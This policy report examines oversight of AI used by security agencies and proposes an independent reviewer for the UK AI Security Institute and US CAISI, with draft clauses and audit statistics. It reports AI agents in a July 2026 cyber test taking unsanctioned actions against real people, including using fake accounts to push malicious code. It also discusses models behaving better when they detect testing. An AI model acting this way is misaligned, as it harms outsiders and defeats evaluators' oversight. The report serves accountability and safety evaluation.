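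The reviewer needs a dated record of every retraining and change of settings, including who authorised it. The agency should repeat its tests after each change, and also test on recent data, because the people it screens will change even if the system does not. The Technology Advisory Panel also asks about chains of models, in which one system's output goes straight into another as data, so errors can spread without anyone seeing them.

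It would help if permissions to use AI systems expired. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner treats each application as a new decision and expects the agencies to report what they did under the last one. Renewing permission to use an AI system could work the same way, and could depend partly on the share of the system's flags that proved right.

Suppliers create a difficulty that reviewers of legal powers seldom face. An agency that buys a system may not know what data the supplier trained it on, and the supplier may regard that information as a trade secret. The panel's questions cover what the supplier can promise about its data, and whether the agency's own data could leak to the supplier when the agency adapts the model. The contract may also forbid the agency from showing technical documents to anyone else. Since most reviewers cannot compel a private company to answer, the agency should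 sign a contract that lets the reviewer run tests and read the technical documents, requires notice of updates, and keeps the logs in the agency's hands. Horsley has begun discussing future oversight with New Zealand's agencies, and he sees an opportunity to build it in while their use of AI is still at an early stage.

A similar problem arises when an agency searches data that stays on someone else's computers. Britain's 2024 Act requires a warrant for this. But IPCO thinks that auditing these searches may often be technically impossible, or bad for security because a log on the other organisation's computers could reveal whom the agency is interested in. The agency could keep its own log, but an inspector would have no outside record to compare it with.

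Few overseers are equipped to test AI systems on their own. According to IGIS's *AI Transparency Statement 2026* (2026), all the staff of the Australian Inspector-General had received basic training in AI by May 2026, but the office did not yet use AI for its main work. When it does, it will have to use platforms that its parent department supplies. Two years earlier, Jessup had found that some of the agencies were already using AI to monitor their AI models. A reviewer without comparable tools may have to rely on the results of the agency's own checks.

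### What agencies have reason to keep secret

People who know what behaviour a system flags can avoid it. A suspect could learn from a list of data sources which phone or payment service to stop using, and hostile hackers could target a supplier if its name were published. Horsley accepted that covert work limits how far the agencies can explain their AI to the public. These are good reasons to keep data sources, scoring rules and individual cases in closed material, which the reviewer can read but not publish.

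Security agencies have weaker reasons for hiding what kinds of AI system they have. CSIS told journalists that it would try out AI tools for transcription, translation and document analysis in 2026, according to CKOM, and disclosing this seems unlikely to help a spy. In 2024 a federal advisory group wanted Canada's security agencies to explain publicly, and in detail, how they use AI and plan to use it, as meadowlakeNOW reported. A detailed account may be too much to ask for some tools, but an agency could at least publish how many systems it has and the general purpose of each.

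A reviewer could also publish some error rates. If Parliament learns that only 1% of a system's flags are correct, it can ask what happens to the 99% of people who were wrongly flagged, while suspects learn almost nothing about how to avoid being flagged. The share of real targets that the system misses is more sensitive, because a high figure might encourage people to risk detection. A reviewer could reasonably leave that figure out of the public report.

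## Auditing a state AI evaluation body

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test AI systems itself, unlike most overseers of security agencies. But no outside body has the specific job of checking whether AISI's tests are sound, though ministers, government auditors and MPs each see part of its work. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is even harder to check, because the US government has refused to release details of its framework for testing new models.

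### Who checks AISI now

AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, so ministers answer for it in Parliament. They can ask its directors for any test record, but they also use its findings to defend their policies, so they have little reason to look for mistakes. At the end of November, the AISI web page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* still showed the institute under its old department (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

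The National Audit Office, which audits government spending on Parliament's behalf, is more independent. It has a legal right to departments' documents and can examine whether a public body spends its money economically and effectively, though it may not question the merits of a policy. It could ask what AISI gets for its £66 million a year. But it covers all of central government, and judging whether a simulated computer network is realistic is quite different from its usual work.

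Committees of MPs can hold hearings, but they depend on AISI's cooperation. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee, which was finishing an inquiry, asked to meet AISI. AISI took almost two months to confirm the request, then proposed a date during the party conferences, when MPs would be away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained about this to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter of 7 September headed *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). AISI had spent part of the summer investigating a serious incident in its own tests, which may explain some of the delay. It appeared before the committee in October, on a panel with senior government officials.

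A statute could have given AISI clearer duties. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, promised to make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute into a separate public body with more independence from ministers. Two years later there was still no such law. When an MP asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for AISI, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Regulation at the point of use is little help with the most advanced models, which AISI tries to test before anyone uses them.

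In its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, but the lack of an outside check on AISI itself was not among them. Four of the gaps directly concern AISI's work: the state has no legal right to test models, nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable, no independent party verifies companies' safety claims, and nobody has the power to halt a release. The committee also found weak controls on companies' internal use of models before release, and no duty to produce safety evidence beforehand or report incidents afterwards. The remaining gaps concern irreversible releases, liability for harm, and whistleblower protection.

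### Testing in the United States

CAISI's five agreements with developers are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. In practice the government has gone further, temporarily blocking Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In July two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

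Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026, concluded that the administration had in practice created a licensing system. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

An ordinary licensing authority publishes its criteria, gives reasons for a refusal and lets the applicant appeal. If an American official can delay a model without calling the delay a refusal, an auditor may find no decision to examine. The auditor would have to start with the correspondence to establish which tests CAISI ran, what it told the White House, and whether the restrictions on a model followed from the results. The Commerce Department's inspector general and Congress's audit office could both ask for CAISI's records, but they would find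 it harder to get the White House's side of the correspondence.

### AISI's record

AISI has achieved a lot in three years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with recruiting leading technical staff for less than private-sector salaries. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Other national institutes and independent evaluators now use AISI's testing software, Inspect. Westminster Brief reports that a minister told MPs in May 2026 that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have worked with all the leading companies before they released their models.

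It has also disclosed embarrassing facts about itself, including a serious incident in July 2026 and a mistake in its most widely reported test.

AISI's defenders could reasonably object that an audit would take up the time of its technical staff, its scarcest resource. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call these staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Answering an auditor would leave them less time to test models that developers may release within a week. Companies might also share less with AISI if an auditor could also read the material. Both objections are reasons for a small audit that mostly uses records AISI already has and takes place after testing ends. But an undetected error could do more damage as ministers rely more on AISI.

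### Terms of access

In September 2026 AISI lost early access to the newest American models for 17 days. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which by 25 September was the second model in a month that it had not submitted, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

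No agreement between AISI and a company could have prevented this, because the request came from the company's own government. AISI's director publicly acknowledged the lack of access, and the press had already reported the reason. A company that refuses for its own reasons may attract less attention. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was already concerned that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release (WiredGov). It asked the government to name any that had refused (Professional Security, *MPs on AI*).

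An auditor should therefore read every agreement in full and compare it with a log of requests. For each model, the log would list what AISI asked for, what it received and how many days it had before release. AISI may, for example, get a version with the safeguards switched off, or only the version that the public will use. Testing only the public version could make a dangerous model look safe, since an attacker may later find a way around the safeguards. AISI sometimes gets more access than the public. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that neither company sold.

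Companies have good reasons to keep some of this confidential, since a description of how a model is built could help a competitor. But a company may also want to hide a result because it is embarrassing. The agreement could require the company to mark each passage it wants withheld and give a reason. The auditor could then read the whole document and judge whether the reasons are sound. The general terms, such as the number of days allowed and any right to comment on a draft, seem safe to publish.

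The auditor should also check which models AISI leaves out. In February 2025 ministers promised that it would test models wherever they came from, whether or not they were publicly downloadable (Parallel Parliament (2025)). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects cheap, downloadable Chinese models to spread quickly. AISI can test those without anyone's permission. If it mostly tests models from companies that cooperate, its results will provide little information about other companies' models.

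### Whether the tests are valid

A test is valid if it measures what the tester says it measures. A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, which would make the test less valid. AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which had been the most aggressive model in their tests. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

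This disagreement matters because the first explanation is good news and the second means that the test no longer works. An auditor could ask AISI to run crude and very realistic versions of the same task. If a model behaves well only in the crude version, it probably recognised the test. The auditor can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks artificial, though a model may recognise a test without writing this down.

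Difficulty labels also need checking. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private testing firm Irregular sorted hacking challenges into easy, medium, hard and elite. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges but 39% of the hard ones, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The labels evidently did not match how difficult the challenges were for the models. A minister who hears that a model has passed a "hard" test should therefore ask what an earlier model or a skilled human scored on it.

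Inspect's popularity also has a drawback, because two institutes that use the same software may make the same mistake. If their results match, outsiders will usually treat the second as confirmation of the first. An auditor could have someone rerun a few important tests with different software.

### Publication and ministers' influence

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, 2026) and that nobody had reliable proof these methods would work for more powerful systems. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate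 with Andy Burnham*, 2026), which his office did.

It is good that the public can read such a blunt letter within a day. But the letter also supported Burnham's case to MPs for "a new conversation about AI" and a G20 agreement in 2027. An auditor would ask who suggested the letter, whether anyone in the prime minister's office saw a draft, and whether AISI had sent ministers other warnings that were never published. There may be innocent answers to all of these questions, but without a record, outsiders see only the advice that ministers chose to release.

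The best protection is a register in which AISI would record the question, model and method before each evaluation begins, and later whether it finished the test and published the result. If AISI completed 40 evaluations in a year and published 12, the auditor could read the other 28 and check whether they were less interesting, more dangerous to publish or more awkward for someone than the published ones. The auditor should also compare each draft that went to a company or minister with the published version, and ask AISI to explain any conclusion that became milder.

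### Staff moves and dual roles

AISI recruits from the same small group of experts as the companies it tests. Some of its staff have presumably worked for those companies, and others will hope to. Banning such people would leave AISI with few staff who understand the models. But an evaluator who expects to apply for a job at a company has a reason to judge it leniently, and one who left a company on bad terms may judge it too harshly.

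In 2024, a House of Lords committee recommended stronger governance in AISI's parent department and in regulators to reduce the risk of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", as IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reported. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, had told the committee he was worried that private companies were defining where the frontier of AI lay, which gave them a potential conflict of interest.

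In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote a letter on *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI, and had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions.

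Her question about ARIA also applies to AISI. An evaluator with shares in one company can step aside and let a colleague test that company's models. This works badly for the head of an organisation, whose decisions about budgets and priorities affect every company. Jade Leung has a different kind of dual role, as AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She has no evident financial conflict, but she may advise ministers on a policy and then help lead the organisation that tests whether the policy is working.

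An auditor could ask for a list of everyone who worked on each evaluation, with their employers over the last three years, any shares they hold and any job offers they are considering. AISI could publish the totals without naming junior staff. The auditor could then check whether evaluators with ties to a company reached milder conclusions about its models than their colleagues. With so few evaluations, the auditor could detect only a large bias this way.

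### The incident of July 2026

AISI tests models' ability to carry out cyber attacks under what it calls deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. These conditions show the worst a model can do, but they also mean that a model that goes outside the exercise can reach real people.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. They occurred in 10 of the attempts (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Mythos 5 carried out most of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol a few. In one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. These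 efforts failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. But the agents' activity had begun on 25 July, so they may have been active for up to three days before anyone stopped them. An auditor would care more about that delay than about how quickly AISI responded once its team noticed.

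AISI had not expected behaviour this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The auditor should ask what AISI had expected, who approved the internet access, and whether the challenge needed it, since a closed copy of the relevant websites might have worked as well. The auditor should also ask whether staff watched the agents live or only read the logs later, and whether an automatic limit could have stopped the agents.

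AISI deserves credit for publishing its account quickly and in unusual detail, including the number of failures. But it investigated itself, and an organisation can do this honestly and still get it wrong. An outside investigator could have asked the developer and the affected organisations what they saw.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, on another occasion, it spent two weeks using AI models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed a flaw in the platform's cloud setup that let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise was sensible, but an auditor should still ask how long the flaw had existed and whether anyone had used it, because a body that holds companies' secrets and unreleased models is an attractive target.

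### What follows a bad result

If AISI finds a serious problem, it can tell the company, warn ministers or publish, but the company decides whether to act. In the United States, a presidential task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models. The British committee listed the lack of such a duty among the ten gaps it identified.

An auditor can find out what difference AISI's findings make by following each serious one. The auditor would record when AISI told the company, what the company changed, whether AISI tested the model again, and whether the release came before or after the repair. The number of vulnerabilities that companies fixed before release would be much more informative than the total of "dozens of vulnerabilities" found. The case for compulsory powers would be weaker than MPs believe if companies fixed nearly all of them,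 but ministers would struggle to defend the voluntary arrangement if companies fixed half.

### Auditing the December 2026 cyber report

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), which reports its hardest cyber test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier range, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested for comparison, failed every time.

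AISI disclosed that the models were tested with their cyber safeguards switched off and no security team defending the network, and that a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) correctly concludes that the test shows a big jump in ability, but not that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

AISI published a technical paper with its summary. An auditor would check that paper against the original records, starting with these questions.

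| AISI's finding | What an auditor would ask | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| A setup error gave extra access | Did all three models have it in every run, and which successful runs used it? | Network settings and run logs |
| GPT-6 Astra won all completed runs | Who decided that the stopped run did not count, and was the model stuck at the time? | Fault report, with times |
| AISI planted no way in | Did skilled people who had not built the network try to break in first? | Design papers and results of human tests |
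| The models had no human help | Did staff restart an agent or change its instructions during a run? | Complete transcripts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run | Did it have the same tools, time and budget? | Settings for each model |

The setup error is the most important of these. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, the error cannot by itself have made the network easy. But it might have let the newer models skip a step that would have been hard for them. The auditor could look for successful runs in which the model never used the extra access. If there were none, AISI could correct the error and repeat the test. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, so a repeat would cost little apart from staff time.

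The stopped run matters less. If a model succeeds in all 11 of its completed attempts, an auditor can be 95% confident that its true success rate under the same conditions is at least 76%. Counting the stopped run as a failure would lower that minimum to about 66%. Either way, the model can break into this network in more than half of attempts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 attempts, the minimum is 78%.

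The auditor would then look for outside confirmation. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra also show improvement, but it looks less dramatic. Success on its easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63%, and on a separate set of attack scenarios from 27% to 59%. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. These results do not contradict AISI's, because a single network can suit a model's strengths, while Irregular's challenges cover a range of real software and hardware. But someone who read only AISI's headline might think the new model could break into almost anything.

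Finally, the auditor would ask what officials did with the result. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, told organisations to reassess their resilience straight away, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That advice seems sound even if the setup error helped the model, since better defences are useful either way. A minister who used the same result to justify banning a model would need to account for the error much more carefully.

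### How many evaluations to check

The auditor should pick some evaluations at random, as with MI5's searches of communications records, instead of letting AISI choose them all. But a small sample proves less than people tend to expect.

Suppose the auditor picks 30 evaluations at random and finds no serious fault in any of them. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of 30 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. The highest fault rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

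(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The 30 clean results are therefore compatible with a fault rate of up to about 9.5%. If AISI had published 200 evaluations, as many as 19 could be seriously wrong. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean results, which here gives 10%.

| Evaluations checked, all without fault | Highest plausible fault rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
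| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single fault among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

The formula assumes that the total is much larger than the sample. If AISI had done only 60 evaluations and the auditor checked half of them without finding a fault, at most four of the 60 could plausibly be faulty, or just under 7%. The formula also assumes that the auditor always recognises a fault. An auditor who catches four faults in five would have to raise the 9.5% limit to about 12%. If AISI's list of evaluations is incomplete, the result doesn't cover the ones missing from it.

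AISI probably lacks the staff to support 299 detailed checks, and that many are not needed. One fault in a test of a powerful new model could mislead the prime minister, while ten faults in minor research might do no harm. An auditor with limited time should check every evaluation that ministers have relied on or that AISI completed just before a major release, then take a random sample of the rest. The auditor should report the two results separately, because the first group was not chosen at random and cannot be used to estimate the fault rate among the rest.

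## Writing the law for an AI reviewer

An audit of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needs someone with the legal right to see its records and enough technical staff to understand them. No one seems to have published a proposal for an independent reviewer of AISI or of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Many people have proposed ways to check AI companies, and members of Congress want to establish CAISI in law, but these proposals mostly assume the government's own testers can be trusted.

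### Where to put the job

A government could give the work to an existing overseer, create a new one or leave it to the legislature.

| Option | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the terrorism reviewer's remit | Good with the agencies, by custom; no legal right to AISI's records | One part-time lawyer with advisers | Home Secretary appoints, but AISI belongs to another department | A one-off review could start within days |
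| Extend the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) | Strong legal rights, but only over surveillance | Inspectors and a panel of technologists | High; a senior judge leads it | Has already started on the agencies' AI |
| National Audit Office, or a US inspector general | Legal right to the department's documents | Strong on money, weak on testing models | Very high for the audit office, lower for an inspector general | A study usually takes many months |
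| Create a new reviewer | Whatever the Act provides | Can hire for the job | Depends on the Act | Slowest; needs a bill and then clearances |
| Rely on committees | Mostly what witnesses choose to give | Few specialists | High, unless the governing party protects ministers | Quick to ask, slow to get answers |

Ministers could ask Rupert Jones, the new terrorism reviewer, for a single report on AISI's July 2026 incident, much as they asked David Anderson to review bulk surveillance. Reviewing AISI would be a poor fit as a permanent duty, because Jones already covers two bodies of law part-time and the most likely faults in AISI's work are technical.

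IPCO is the obvious body to check the security agencies' own AI, because its inspectors have clearance and already visit the agencies. Parliament could extend its remit to AI systems that don't depend on surveillance powers, such as a tool that scores applicants for security clearance. But AISI doesn't need surveillance warrants for its tests, so most of IPCO's expertise would be irrelevant to reviewing it.

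The National Audit Office could study AISI without new law. Its head serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove him. But AISI would be one of hundreds of subjects, and the auditors might not return for years.

In the United States, inspectors general have much less security. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, is safer from the president and has some experience of AI. GAO (2025) counted 94 AI-related requirements that apply across the federal government. Judging a cyber test takes much more expertise than counting requirements, but GAO could hire people who have it. GAO is probably the best American body for the job, since the Supreme Court may no longer let Congress protect a reviewer inside the executive branch.

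Legislators can already write letters to find out what a testing body is doing, but letters are evidently not reliable, since two legislators from different parties have had to ask very similar questions. In June 2026 Senator Budd (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Seven weeks later Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked about its lack of permanent leadership, since the department had removed one head, Collin Burns, after four days.

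A new reviewer would take longest to set up. Creating the office without a statute would save time, but could make it easier for the government to dismiss its members during an inquiry. The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board this way in 2022 to investigate major hacks. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions at American phone companies.

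The best arrangement for Britain is probably a new statutory reviewer for AISI, with IPCO responsible for the agencies' AI and an audit office study in the meantime.

### Draft clauses

The following would do for a British Act. A lawyer would need to tighten the wording, but the choices would be the same.

| Clause | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Remit | The reviewer examines whether public bodies that test advanced AI models do so soundly and safely, and how ministers use the results. |
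| Information from the testing body | The body must provide anything it holds or controls that the reviewer requests, within ten working days. No contract limits this duty. |
| Information from companies | A company that has given the body access to a model must answer written questions about that access, and about its response to the findings, within 28 days. |
| Trade secrets | A company may ask the reviewer to omit a passage, giving reasons. The reviewer decides, and the company has 14 days to go to court. |
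| Technical staff | The reviewer appoints staff and sets their pay. Nobody may work on a review of an organisation that employed them in the last two years, or join one within a year of reviewing it. |
| Publication | The reviewer publishes each report 30 days after sending ministers the draft. Ministers may remove only passages that would harm national security, and the report must mark each removal. |
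| Response | Within 60 days, the minister and the testing body must each accept or reject every recommendation, with reasons. |
| Budget | Parliament votes the reviewer's budget separately, at no less than 2% of the testing body's. |
| Removal | The reviewer serves one six-year term. Only both Houses may remove the reviewer, for misconduct or incapacity, and a deputy fills any vacancy at once. |

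The remit describes a function instead of naming an agency because agencies' names change. AISI has changed its name and its department since 2023. In the United States, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its third name. The draft law also gives the reviewer no power to advise on whether a particular model should be released, because a reviewer who gave such advice would soon have to judge decisions it had influenced.

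The sentence about contracts is there because companies will want confidentiality agreements. By contrast, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would also put CAISI into law, limits access to confidential material to CAISI and the company that supplied it, with no exception for an auditor. It also lets the company decide what is confidential. GAO has its own general right to federal records, but a company's lawyers could argue that the newer and more specific law overrides it. The bill does ask GAO for a report, but the report is about regulations that hold back AI innovation.

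Parliament could give the reviewer no power over companies, a narrow power to ask about their dealings with AISI, or a general power to inspect them. The draft chooses the narrow power because a general one would make the reviewer a kind of regulator. However, the reviewer can't question a company that never cooperates with AISI, which gives companies a slight incentive not to cooperate. The reviewer can at least publish the names of companies that refused to give AISI a model.

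On trade secrets, the House committee's text forbids CAISI from making public anything a company has supplied unless the company consents. A company could use this veto to suppress a fact that is embarrassing but would not help a competitor. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, takes a better approach to developers' own reports on new models, allowing them to black out material only on listed grounds, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A British Act could use a similar list and make the reviewer, rather than the company, apply it.

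The reviewer should also avoid collecting companies' files. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The reviewer could read the records on AISI's computers and keep only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. AISI would have to preserve the originals so a later reviewer could check an old finding.

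The staffing clause sets no maximum, whereas the House text allows CAISI to hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove that cap but withdrew it because he didn't yet know the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the sponsor doesn't know the right number now, a fixed one will probably be wrong in five years.

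Under the House text, CAISI's director may publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so an order to stop publishing would not break the law. The reviewer should therefore be free to report how many evaluations a testing body left unpublished and who decided not to publish them.

The 60-day response period follows existing practice, as British governments normally aim to answer select committees within two months. The Act should require AISI to reply separately from the minister, because the two may disagree. It should also protect AISI staff who approach the reviewer on their own initiative, whereas the Australian monitor's statute protects only those who answer a formal demand.

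Two per cent of AISI's £66 million is £1.32 million. Six people at about £150,000 each, including overheads, would cost £900,000 and leave £420,000 for secure rooms, computing and outside experts. The same formula would fail in the United States, where Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026. Two per cent of that is at most $200,000, which would hardly pay for one good specialist. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year, which Obernolte himself called insufficient. GAO would therefore have to pay for its audits from its own, much larger budget.

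The House text also ends CAISI's legal basis after five years. An expiry date can force a legislature to reconsider a power, but the reviewer's office should last as long as the state tests models.

### The first year

The timetable assumes that nobody on the new team has clearance and that the government expedites developed vetting, so that it takes four months.

| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer, deputy and first technical staff apply for clearance and publish their financial interests. AISI starts a register of all its evaluations. |
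| 2–4 | The team interviews companies, former AISI staff and outside testers, and repeats one published test with different software. |
| 5–6 | With clearance, the team reads the agreements with companies, the log of access requests and the records of the July 2026 incident. |
| 7–8 | The team checks the evaluations that ministers have relied on, and ten others picked at random. |
| 9 | AISI and the companies correct errors of fact, while ministers check for secrets. |
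| 10 | The reviewer publishes the first report. |
| 12 | The minister and AISI respond. |

If clearance takes the usual six months, the report slips to month 12 and the responses fall outside the first year. The team might save time by starting with material that is commercially confidential but not secret in the government's sense, since a lower clearance or a signed agreement could be enough to see it.

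Ten random checks are too few to judge the overall reliability of AISI's evaluations. Even if all ten evaluations are sound, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fault rate is about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). The first report should therefore describe particular faults and the state of AISI's records, and estimate overall reliability only once the sample has grown.

### What the rival proposals would check

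Most proposals for overseeing AI concern the companies that build it. They differ in who would do the checking and who would pay.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposed a statute making AISI a technical body independent of ministers. AISI would develop tests and support outside assessments of developers but would not regulate them, because the institute thought AISI would lose the companies' trust if it did. The institute pointed to the government's failure to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent as intended, a failure that made the centre less effective and that the government could easily repeat.

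Arm's-length status would make it harder for ministers to soften AISI's findings, but it would provide no check on whether those findings were right. It might even reduce scrutiny, because ministers could not call for test records as easily as they can from a part of their own department. Arm's-length status would therefore work well alongside an independent reviewer.

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, favoured a new British regulator to oversee the development of the most advanced AI, using flexible principles instead of detailed rules. The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator. Either regulator would check companies. If AISI became the regulator, an error in one of its tests could lead directly to a binding order, which would strengthen the case for an outside reviewer.

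*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors read a developer's confidential records, interview its staff, and check its safety claims and its practices across the whole company. There would be four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which the paper equates with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to achieve the top two levels. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of public companies, would set standards and could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation. Its role would not extend to AISI or CAISI.

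An industry-funded watchdog has had the most support from AI companies. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra). Finra is a private organisation, funded by brokers, that regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of 2026. Participation would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

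According to a July report in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* later described a draft order that had circulated inside the administration but had not been issued.

The main worry about a Finra for AI is who would control it. The Council on Foreign Relations compared industry funding to the way banks paid for the credit ratings of their own products before the 2008 crisis. It wanted money from outside the industry to pay for writing the safety standards, with companies funding only shared testing equipment. Public members outnumber industry members on Finra's board, a safeguard that dates from a 1996 enforcement case against its predecessor. But Finra has asked for permission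 to give industry the majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Steele (2026) concluded more broadly in *Financial Crises Teach Us* that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could block AI releases from the day it opens. He compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration.

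According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days at first and then for 90. GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

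That last clause is the closest any of these proposals comes to an independent reviewer, and Congress could extend it to CAISI with a single sentence. The need for a reviewer was clearer in an earlier, broader draft, which Cybersecurity Dive reported would have had CAISI certify the verifiers and receive their audits.

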